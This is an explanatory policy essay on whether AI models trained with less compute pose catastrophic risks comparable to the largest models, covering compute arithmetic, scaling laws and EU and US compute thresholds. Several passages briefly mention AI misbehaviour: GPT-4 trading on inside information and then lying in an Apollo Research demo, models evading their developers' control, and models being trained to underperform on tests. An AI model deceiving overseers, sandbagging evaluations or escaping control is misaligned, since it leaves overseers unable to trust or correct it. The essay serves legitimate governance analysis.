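# Do AI models trained with less compute pose catastrophic risks comparable to those of the largest models?

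## Training compute, capability and risk

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In 2023 governments began to write it into rules as a quick way to identify models that might be dangerous, on the assumption that the largest training runs produce the most dangerous models. If models trained with far less compute can do comparable damage, such rules miss them. Discussion of this damage focuses mainly on attacks on computer networks, biological attacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

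"Low-compute", "small" and "openly released" are three different properties, though people often treat them as the same. Simple arithmetic is enough to distinguish them.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text (typically a short word or part of a longer one), and a program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions.

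Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, which defends compute as a first filter for regulators, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. One Nvidia A100 chip, at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

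A rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, and its results are good to about one significant figure at most.

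Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which the model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those that a given token passes through. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 sub-networks and uses 16 per token, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

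DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024, makes a good worked example. The company DeepSeek later built its reasoning model R1 on it, with the same architecture: 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) records. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3. So:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

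That is about 17,000 A100 chips running at full speed for a week. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give an answer eighteen times too large. As a rough check, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of training runs, gives 4.0 × 10^24 for the May 2025 version of R1, which is V3 with further training.

The figure for V3 covers pre-training, the long run over a general body of text, but not post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that regulators could ignore post-training compute, since it usually added around 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Yet they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Their percentages are also probably too low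 now. According to GenAI Assembling, Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated virtual machines to train and evaluate Kimi K3, which suggests that post-training added more than 1%. The V3 figure also leaves out the developer's experiments and abandoned runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that most of this spending goes to work other than the final run.

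Inference compute, which is separate from training compute, is the number of operations a computer performs each time someone runs the finished model. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, with no step to adjust the parameters. In one government test of Kimi K3's hacking ability, described by TechInformed, the evaluators allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. With 104 billion active parameters, an attempt that used all of those tokens would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or two millionths of a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A developer trains the model once, and each later use, including a harmful one, takes far less compute than training.

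Inference compute can also replace some training compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, compares V4-Flash (13 billion active parameters) with V4-Pro (49 billion). The smaller model reached similar results on reasoning tasks when given more tokens to think with, but it still trailed on factual knowledge and on the hardest tasks that require acting over many steps. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but the pattern is plausible because extra thinking helps a model use what it knows and does little to supply facts it never learned.

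### What a scaling law predicts

The case for watching compute rests on scaling laws. These are curves that researchers fit to families of models, and they relate training compute to loss, the model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen before. A common form is

L(C) = E + A / C^α

where E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the removable part of the error by the same factor. The curve is smooth enough for a developer to train a few small models and forecast the loss of a large one. It holds for a given design and training method, and only if the developer has enough good data to go with the extra compute.

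Loss is an average over all the test text, which includes recipes, court rulings, football reports and computer code. A model could learn to find its way through a corporate network with hardly any visible change in its loss, because that skill contributes almost nothing to the average. So although a scaling law predicts that a larger model will be better in general, it does not predict whether the model will have a particular dangerous skill, or at what level of compute the skill will appear.

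*The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the classic example of a sudden jump in capability. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance rose well above chance once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers doubt that such jumps are real and argue that all-or-nothing scoring makes gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a task has twenty steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%.

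The sceptics' point is little reassurance about danger, because real-world outcomes are often all-or-nothing too. An intruder who completes nineteen steps of a twenty-step attack may achieve very little.

The relationship between scale and capability is even looser across developers. *Think Fast* (2026) measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success without first writing out its reasoning. Google's Gemma 4 31B, with 31 billion parameters, scored 1.05 minutes, matching models more than thirty times its size. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, scored 0.10 minutes, in the range of models with one to three billion. The study did not tailor its prompts to each model, which may have lowered some scores. For instance, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored half as well as its predecessor K2.5, although it does better on most other tests.

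Models with similar capabilities can also differ widely in training compute. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, xAI's Grok 4 scores 147.4 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 86 times as much compute to train. That estimate is speculative, but an error large enough to account for the whole gap would be remarkable. K2.5 came out half a year later and benefited from newer methods and perhaps from training on stronger models' outputs.

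### Three meanings of "fewer FLOPs"

A low-compute model may mean one trained with fewer FLOPs than the largest models of the day. In this sense GPT-4, which led the field in 2023, is now a low-compute model, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 24 times as much training compute. The standard for comparison is rising quickly. The first model in Epoch's data above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch projected around thirty such models by the start of 2027.

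"Trained with less compute" may also mean trained below a legal threshold. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which GPT-4 exceeds. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, just under the threshold. The EU's AI Act also counts post-training compute, and about 3% more compute would put V4-Pro over, so public figures cannot settle whether it is below the threshold.

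The phrase may also mean that the model fits on a consumer machine. Whether it fits depends on the memory it needs, which is set by total parameters rather than training compute. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, a model with 20 billion parameters needs about 10 gigabytes, which a good home computer can hold. V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 800 gigabytes. The smallest member of the *K2-Horizon* (2026) family has around one billion parameters and suits devices with little memory. Its pre-training took about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the level at which arithmetic appeared in GPT-3.

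A larger model can take less compute to train than a smaller one. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, which amounts to roughly 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has less than a fifth as many parameters but took almost three times as much compute to train.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Whether a model is open-weight depends on what its developer decides to do after training, so it is a separate question from how much compute the training used. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, having trained it with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Kimi K3 is also open-weight. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 2.8 trillion parameters with 104 billion active, so the model passes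 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot had trained an earlier model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, by contrast, is the smallest model in its series, and its weights are closed.

The table gives the best public training compute figures for models that often come up in the debate. Figures marked 6ND were calculated with the formula and cover pre-training only. The labels "confident", "likely" and "speculative" are Epoch AI's.

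| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | open | about 5 × 10^23 | Rough estimate: OpenAI reported almost ten times fewer chip-hours than for gpt-oss-120b |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6ND estimate |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 4.9 × 10^24 | Epoch AI estimate, confident |
| GLM-5.2 | open | no known figure | Its forerunner GLM-5 comes to about 6.8 × 10^24 by 6ND |
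| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open | 9.7 × 10^24 | 6ND estimate |
| Kimi K3 | open | no known figure | Above 10^25 if trained on more than about 16 trillion tokens |
| GPT-4 | closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI estimate, likely |
| Grok 4 | closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | Epoch AI estimate, speculative |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos | closed | no known figure | Developers have not disclosed it |

The GLM-5 estimate combines the 40 billion active parameters given in *GLM-5* (2026) with the 28.5 trillion tokens reported in Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, may have trained GLM-5.2 further, so the true figure could be higher.

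Comparing models trained with less compute to the frontier (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) requires a number in the last row, which outsiders try to infer from prices. One commenter on the LessWrong post *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 has 650 billion active parameters and Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion. The same commenter guessed 65 billion for Kimi K3, which turned out to have 104 billion. Such guesses may be good enough to rank models, but they are too imprecise to support a claim such as "as dangerous as Mythos at a hundredth of the compute".

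### From capability to risk

A dangerous capability is one that could contribute directly to large-scale harm, such as the ability to carry out a network attack unaided. Training compute affects risk mainly by affecting a model's capabilities, which are only one of several factors that determine how much harm results.

Propensity is a model's tendency, as distinct from its ability, to act in harmful or unauthorised ways. When a person misuses a model, the intent comes from the person, and propensity matters mainly because it affects whether the model complies. Propensity matters far more in a loss of control, which can happen without a human attacker.

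Risk also depends on who can use the model and at what price. Open weights widen access, but less so when the model is very large. Kimi K3 needs server hardware, and at launch Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* contrasts these prices with R1's low ones. A model that runs on a laptop is available to many more people, and no provider has a record of its use.

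Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its users, filtering its answers and limiting who may log in. A company that keeps a model's weights private can maintain all of these and tighten them after an incident. Once the weights are public, users can remove the refusals and run the model where nobody monitors it.

The last factor is society's defences, such as software patches, intrusion detection, and checks by companies that synthesise DNA to order. Heim and Koessler say a compute threshold should be adjusted for factors including society's ability to cope with attacks and the number, skill and willingness of malicious actors.

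The government test of Kimi K3 left out several conditions of a real attack. American and British evaluators ran the model on a cyber range, a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses, and gave it a foothold inside. No defenders were present, and the model faced no penalty for easily detected commands. According to TechInformed, the closed American models in the comparison ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on. This is the right design for comparing capability, but it provides little evidence about which model would be more useful to an actual criminal.

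### What "comparable" can mean

One way to compare risk is by the worst case, meaning whether a model trained with less compute could cause as much harm in a single use as a frontier model, either in the hands of a competent person or acting alone. This depends mostly on the model's capability. If a model cannot complete the hardest step of a biological attack, a million downloads will not make it able to.

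The other reading asks about expected harm across all users. For misuse, a crude version looks like this:

expected extra harm = attempts × share that safeguards let through × uplift × harm per success

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of succeeding, compared with the tools they already had. In a hypothetical example, a thousand people want to carry out a certain attack. A closed frontier model raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, but its safeguards stop 99% of them, so it leads to one extra successful attack. A weaker open-weight model raises the chance by only one point but has no safeguards to stop anyone, so it leads to ten. If every attack does the same damage, the weaker model is ten times as dangerous. But if each success with the frontier model does a hundred times the damage, because it opens up better-defended targets, the frontier model is more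 dangerous.

Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether models trained with less compute are as dangerous as the largest ones. Someone who fears a single engineered pandemic will care about the worst case, while someone who runs hospital networks has reason to care about the total number of competent attackers.

The formula needs two qualifications. Uplift depends on what is already available, so the tenth open-weight model at a given level adds much less than the first. For accidents and loss of control, wide use increases the risk from frontier models. Heim and Koessler point out that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a failure can do more harm.

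Rare outcomes can also account for most of the expected harm from releasing a model. The LessWrong post on Kimi K3 gives a modest rise in ordinary trouble as the median result of releasing the weights, with around a 10% chance that people would regret the release and about a 2% chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake. Those numbers are one writer's guesses, but the post is right to estimate the worse outcomes separately. Most of the expected harm may come from that 2% chance, which no benchmark measures, even if the most likely result is mild.

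## The view that danger follows training compute

People who want governments to track training compute usually start from the worst case, in which a developer trains a model larger than any before it and the model has a dangerous ability that nobody intended or tested for. Training on general text makes this possible because the developer does not choose each skill the model learns. A company that trains a better programming assistant also gets a model that is better at spotting flaws in other people's software. A model that can complete a long task without help is also harder to supervise.

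Pistillo and colleagues give an early example in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the testing organisation Apollo Research showed GPT-4 trading on inside information in a simulated job and then lying about it, although nobody had instructed it to do either. A list of known dangers will always leave out those nobody has thought of, so on this view regulators need an early measure of general capability. Training compute is the closest approximation they have before a model exists.

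### The harms that the laws name

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, reserves its heaviest duties on model developers for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65), which Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure* reproduces, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and must be able to spread at scale. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

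The Act's definition therefore ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 (copy at PPC Land, 2025) likewise describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. If a model could help someone start an epidemic but was two years behind the best models in general ability, the danger it posed might not count as a systemic risk on a literal reading of Article 3(65).

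The Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, cover more than training compute. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists risks that include lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. According to the recital, these risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depend on how the developer releases the model and whether users can remove its guardrails. The last two factors have little to do with training compute.

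A Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, narrows the list to four risks that developers must always assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control (Vanschoren, 2025, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*).

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, starts from the size of the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of these ways:

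- by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is more concrete than the European one and does not mention general capability. But it covers only "frontier models", which the law defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a model trained with a tenth of that compute shut down a hospital network and killed a hundred patients, the incident would fall outside the definition.

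### From operations to risk

Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute tends to lower a model's loss, that models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and that more capable models tend to pose more risk. People can misuse a more capable model for worse purposes, and it can do more damage if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Because these relationships are imprecise, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

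Compute can be a weak predictor of risk even if each of the three links between them is fairly strong. Suppose each link had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk between models. The 0.8 is invented, since nobody has measured the last link.

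A weak signal can still be worth using if it is cheap and available early, and most of Heim and Koessler's argument is about these advantages. Developers have to choose the model's size and the amount of data before a large training run, so they can estimate the compute in advance. Regulators can then ask for precautions during training, such as protecting the parameters from theft. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, and Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of the results highly unreliable.

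Outsiders can also check the training compute a developer reports. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or training data. To verify a capability score, an outsider needs access to the model and might have to repeat the tests.

Evading a legal compute threshold by cutting compute also leaves the developer with a weaker model, whereas a developer that wants a low score on a capability test might train the model to do badly on the test and keep the ability. Heim and Koessler make the claim about compute for a given design and training method. It does not hold between developers with very different methods, such as those of Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5.

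The last advantage of a high compute threshold is that it spares small companies and universities, which can't afford such large training runs. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an optimistic price for chip rental and excluding staff and experiments. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, the $7 million run would cost about $700,000 after seven years, and a fixed threshold would cover much smaller companies.

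### A filter, with tests to follow

Heim and Koessler propose that governments use training compute to select models for a closer look, not to restrict them. Evaluations of what those models can do would then determine which protective measures the developer must take. A few precautions could apply as soon as a model exceeds the compute threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if the evaluations find nothing dangerous.

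Proponents of compute thresholds argue that a crude measure, such as training compute, should trigger light duties, and that a better measure can justify heavier ones. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency makes a full ecological risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although some platforms of that size may be harmless.

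The alternative would be to test every model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written shortly after Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, argues that this would mean thousands of evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no serious danger, and that start-ups would struggle to pay for the tests. Pistillo and colleagues report that two models exceeded 10^23 operations in 2017, and that more than 200 did by the time they wrote.

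Transformer describes the target as "anticipated" risks, meaning those from abilities that no model has yet but one may soon gain. The best language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so a new danger will probably appear first in one of the largest. Regulators should test each new generation, and if it proves harmless, they can raise the compute threshold and test the next.

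This is a good argument about where a danger will first appear, but a much weaker guide to where it will be a year or two later. Once a generation of models fails the tests, regulators can no longer justify raising the compute threshold above it, and as methods improve, other developers may reach the same ability with less compute. Transformer notes this problem and sets it aside. Pistillo and colleagues partly answer it by arguing that careful work at the frontier can give society time to prepare defences before a capability spreads. The threshold can therefore serve as an early warning even if it cannot contain the danger.

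Defenders of the filter also accept that it will miss some dangerous models. Heim and Koessler write that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they leave part of that problem to rules for specialised models. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours when researchers used it to search for toxic molecules. Such specialised models, including biological ones, can need very little training compute.

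The defenders concede less about general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler say that the filter removes models that are "highly unlikely" to pose risks of large-scale harm. Pistillo and colleagues say that smaller general-purpose models have not yet posed extreme risks, and conclude that a lower threshold is unwarranted for now. These claims are about the models of 2024 and early 2025, and evidence from later models could overturn them without affecting the rest of the argument. The computer scientist Sara Hooker already doubted in 2024 that compute was a good enough proxy for risk.

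Lennart Heim has become more cautious about relying on training compute. In 2024 he and Koessler expected that post-training would rarely let a model "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more compute, and suggested that regulators could add a safety margin of about a factor of ten. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities had weakened. They attributed this to longer reasoning at the time of use, training data produced by other models, and methods in which a model learns from its own attempts. They still consider compute the best measure available before release, but they would now use a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models of the day rather than to mark a fixed level of capability.

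Heim also co-wrote *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, so the three main defences of the filter are not independent.

### Where the lines are

The United States was the first to set a compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, report how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

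| Law | Line in training operations | Main consequence for the developer | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 with mainly biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notification, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Public safety information and incident reports, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
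| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Safety plans and incident reports from large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU also has a lower compute threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model trained with more than 10^23 operations that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose, which brings basic duties on documentation and copyright. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that smaller variants of a larger model also count as general-purpose if the larger model does. The basic duties therefore apply to a compact model made from a big one, but the duties for systemic risk do not automatically apply.

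The American thresholds are ten times higher than the European one because the Americans wanted to anticipate the next generation of models, whereas the Europeans wanted to oversee the current generation. When Heim and Koessler wrote, a handful of frontier models, such as GPT-4, exceeded the European threshold of 10^25, and none had been officially reported to exceed the American threshold of 10^26. The thresholds have stayed the same since then, while the training compute of frontier models has grown. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training compute was five times the American threshold and fifty times the European one.

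The California and New York thresholds of 10^26 operations still miss some prominent models. Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach that number in pre-training, roughly ten times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2. Unless post-training took an enormous amount of compute, K3 is below both states' thresholds, even if it is above the European one.

In his 2024 veto message, Newsom asked whether a threshold should rest on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. He then commissioned the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes published in June 2025. They found compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on development cost, but advised lawmakers to combine it with other measures for most purposes. They saw promise in risk evaluations and in evidence of a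 model's effects after release, though both have practical problems, and they wanted a way to update thresholds over time. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, which limits the burden on small companies, but it has no measure of capability or risk that could cover a dangerous model that falls below its thresholds. The state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether the definitions need changing.

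New York's legislature tried to cover cheaper models directly. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 included models trained on the outputs of a stronger frontier model, a method called distillation, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

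### Reaching a model below the European line

In the EU, training a model with more than 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two other ways to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if suitable tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

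A developer whose model is above the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can still contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model "exceptionally" poses none, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute (or its cost, duration or energy use), and the kinds of input and output. According to RTR, the Austrian telecoms and media regulator, the others are benchmark results, the model's autonomy and ability to learn new tasks, the tools it can use, and how many business and individual users it has. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

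In principle, this answers the complaint that the Act ignores models trained with less compute. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is very close to the compute threshold, could qualify on its test results without anyone having to determine how much compute its post-training added. But designation becomes harder the further a model falls behind the frontier, because its capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. If its capabilities fall short, the Commission would have to rely on "impact", which the Act does not define here. Counts of registered users may also be a poor measure of an open-weight model's reach, since many people who download such a model never register with its developer.

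The bigger weakness is that designation, the fallback for models below the compute line, will often come after release, whereas the line gives warning before training. The European Commission's *Recital 111* acknowledges that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market. After a late designation, a company can still add safeguards to a closed model, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight one.

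By early October 2026 there was no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model below 10^25 operations. One unofficial website claims that the Commission made designations in May 2026. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so it is best to disregard the claim until an official list or decision supports it.

### Measuring capability directly

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, asked outside experts how regulators might recognise high-impact capabilities without relying on compute. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* combining a model's results on existing tests into a single score. The tests could include MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond (difficult knowledge and science questions), MATH-level-5 (competition mathematics), HumanEval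 (short programming tasks), and parts of two tests of longer software and machine-learning work.

They weight the tests using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in science and programming, that combination serves as a measure of general ability. A regulator then chooses a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities.

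In a made-up example with four equally weighted tests, the reference model scores 60, 50, 70 and 90, for an average of 67.5. A new model scores 75, 60, 80 and 85, for an average of 75, so it qualifies even though it did worse on the last test. In the actual proposal, the weights come from the statistical analysis, which the experts tried out on four tests and more than 30 models. To save work, a model that does poorly on individual tests can skip the rest.

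The research behind the method gives the compute view some of its best support. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues in which three underlying components explained about 97% of the variation in benchmark results between language models. A measure of capability based on these components rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. This is what one would expect if models' skills in different fields improve together as the models grow.

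But those benchmarks did not test for dangerous skills, so the 97% is not evidence that such skills follow the general pattern. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that a basket of tests measures only the skills it covers, and that coding tests would be of no use for assessing biological capabilities. Vanschoren writes in his own study that a model can be below the frontier in general ability and still help with cyberattacks or weapons. He would add safety tests as a second trigger, and reserve the most expensive ones for models that are already highly capable or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

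The choice of reference model greatly affects which models a capability score catches. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, as an example. By DeepSeek's own figures, DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4o on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond, with about a third of the compute needed to cross the European compute threshold. A capability score with GPT-4o as the reference would probably catch many models that the compute threshold misses, but it would catch hardly any if the reference were the best model available at the time. The experts leave the choice of reference to the regulator and recommend reviewing tests and thresholds every six months. They also list ways to stop developers from deliberately underperforming on the tests, which any rule based on scores gives them a reason to do.

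### The dispute over 10^25

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, without reopening the whole Act. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of such progress but does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down.

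Two estimates from defenders of compute thresholds imply that a threshold tracking the frontier and one tracking a fixed level of capability would differ by a factor of about 100 after two years. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold that tracked the frontier would rise from 10^25 FLOP to 1.6 × 10^26 in two years. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, which would lower a threshold for a fixed level of capability from 10^25 to about 1.6 × 10^24 over the same period.

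Political pressure has been towards raising the EU's threshold. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for an increase to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and prominent voice on AI risk, supported revising the threshold and adding a way for developers to rebut it. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

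An internal Commission note from early February 2026, which the news service MLex obtained, listed the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the same note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably cross the 10^25 threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it.

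The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026. The Commission's page for Article 51 gives the law as of that date, including amendments from the Digital Omnibus, a package that revised several parts of the Act. None of the article's text is marked as amended. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that since 2 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the rules for them.

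Raising the compute threshold would make sense if its purpose is to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Even 10^26 might be too low for that, since Epoch AI projects around thirty models above it by the start of 2027. But with a higher threshold, more models would be covered only if they were designated, including some that would have counted as frontier models when the Act was written. If "criteria for systemic risk" in the Commission's note means the criteria for designation, the Commission has postponed work on the part of the Act needed to cover those models.

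## The view that danger does not follow training compute

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), published just after the EU adopted its threshold, calls compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Critics of thresholds have drawn on the essay ever since. Sara Hooker, who ran Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models, accepts that more compute has usually produced better models. But she argues that the improvement gained from extra compute keeps changing, so a fixed number of operations soon stops corresponding to the level of capability it did when legislators chose it.

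### Why the same compute buys different models

Better data directly reduces training compute. Under the formula C = 6 × N × D, if removing duplicate and low-value text lets a developer train on half as many tokens (D) with no loss of quality, the compute (C) also halves. Post-training can improve a model a great deal for little extra compute. Longer reasoning, document search and very long inputs add nothing to the training total because they are used when the finished model runs. For example, a user can paste whole books into some models, which can then work with specialist material that was not in their training data.

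A new architecture, or basic network design, can change how capable a model is for a given amount of training compute. Convolutional networks transformed image recognition in 2012, and earlier forecasts would have been little help to a regulator in predicting the models that followed.

Hooker's main evidence is a series of small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B, with 4.5% as many parameters as BLOOM 176B, outperformed it. Hooker also used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Among models with at most 13 billion parameters, the best daily scores rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years.

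These comparisons count parameters, and the gaps are different when measured in training compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama-3 8B therefore outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, which is still impressive but much less so than the 22-fold difference in size suggests. BLOOM was a large model, but its developers trained it on only about 366 billion tokens, using some 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is roughly half the figure for Llama-3 8B and low by 2024 standards.

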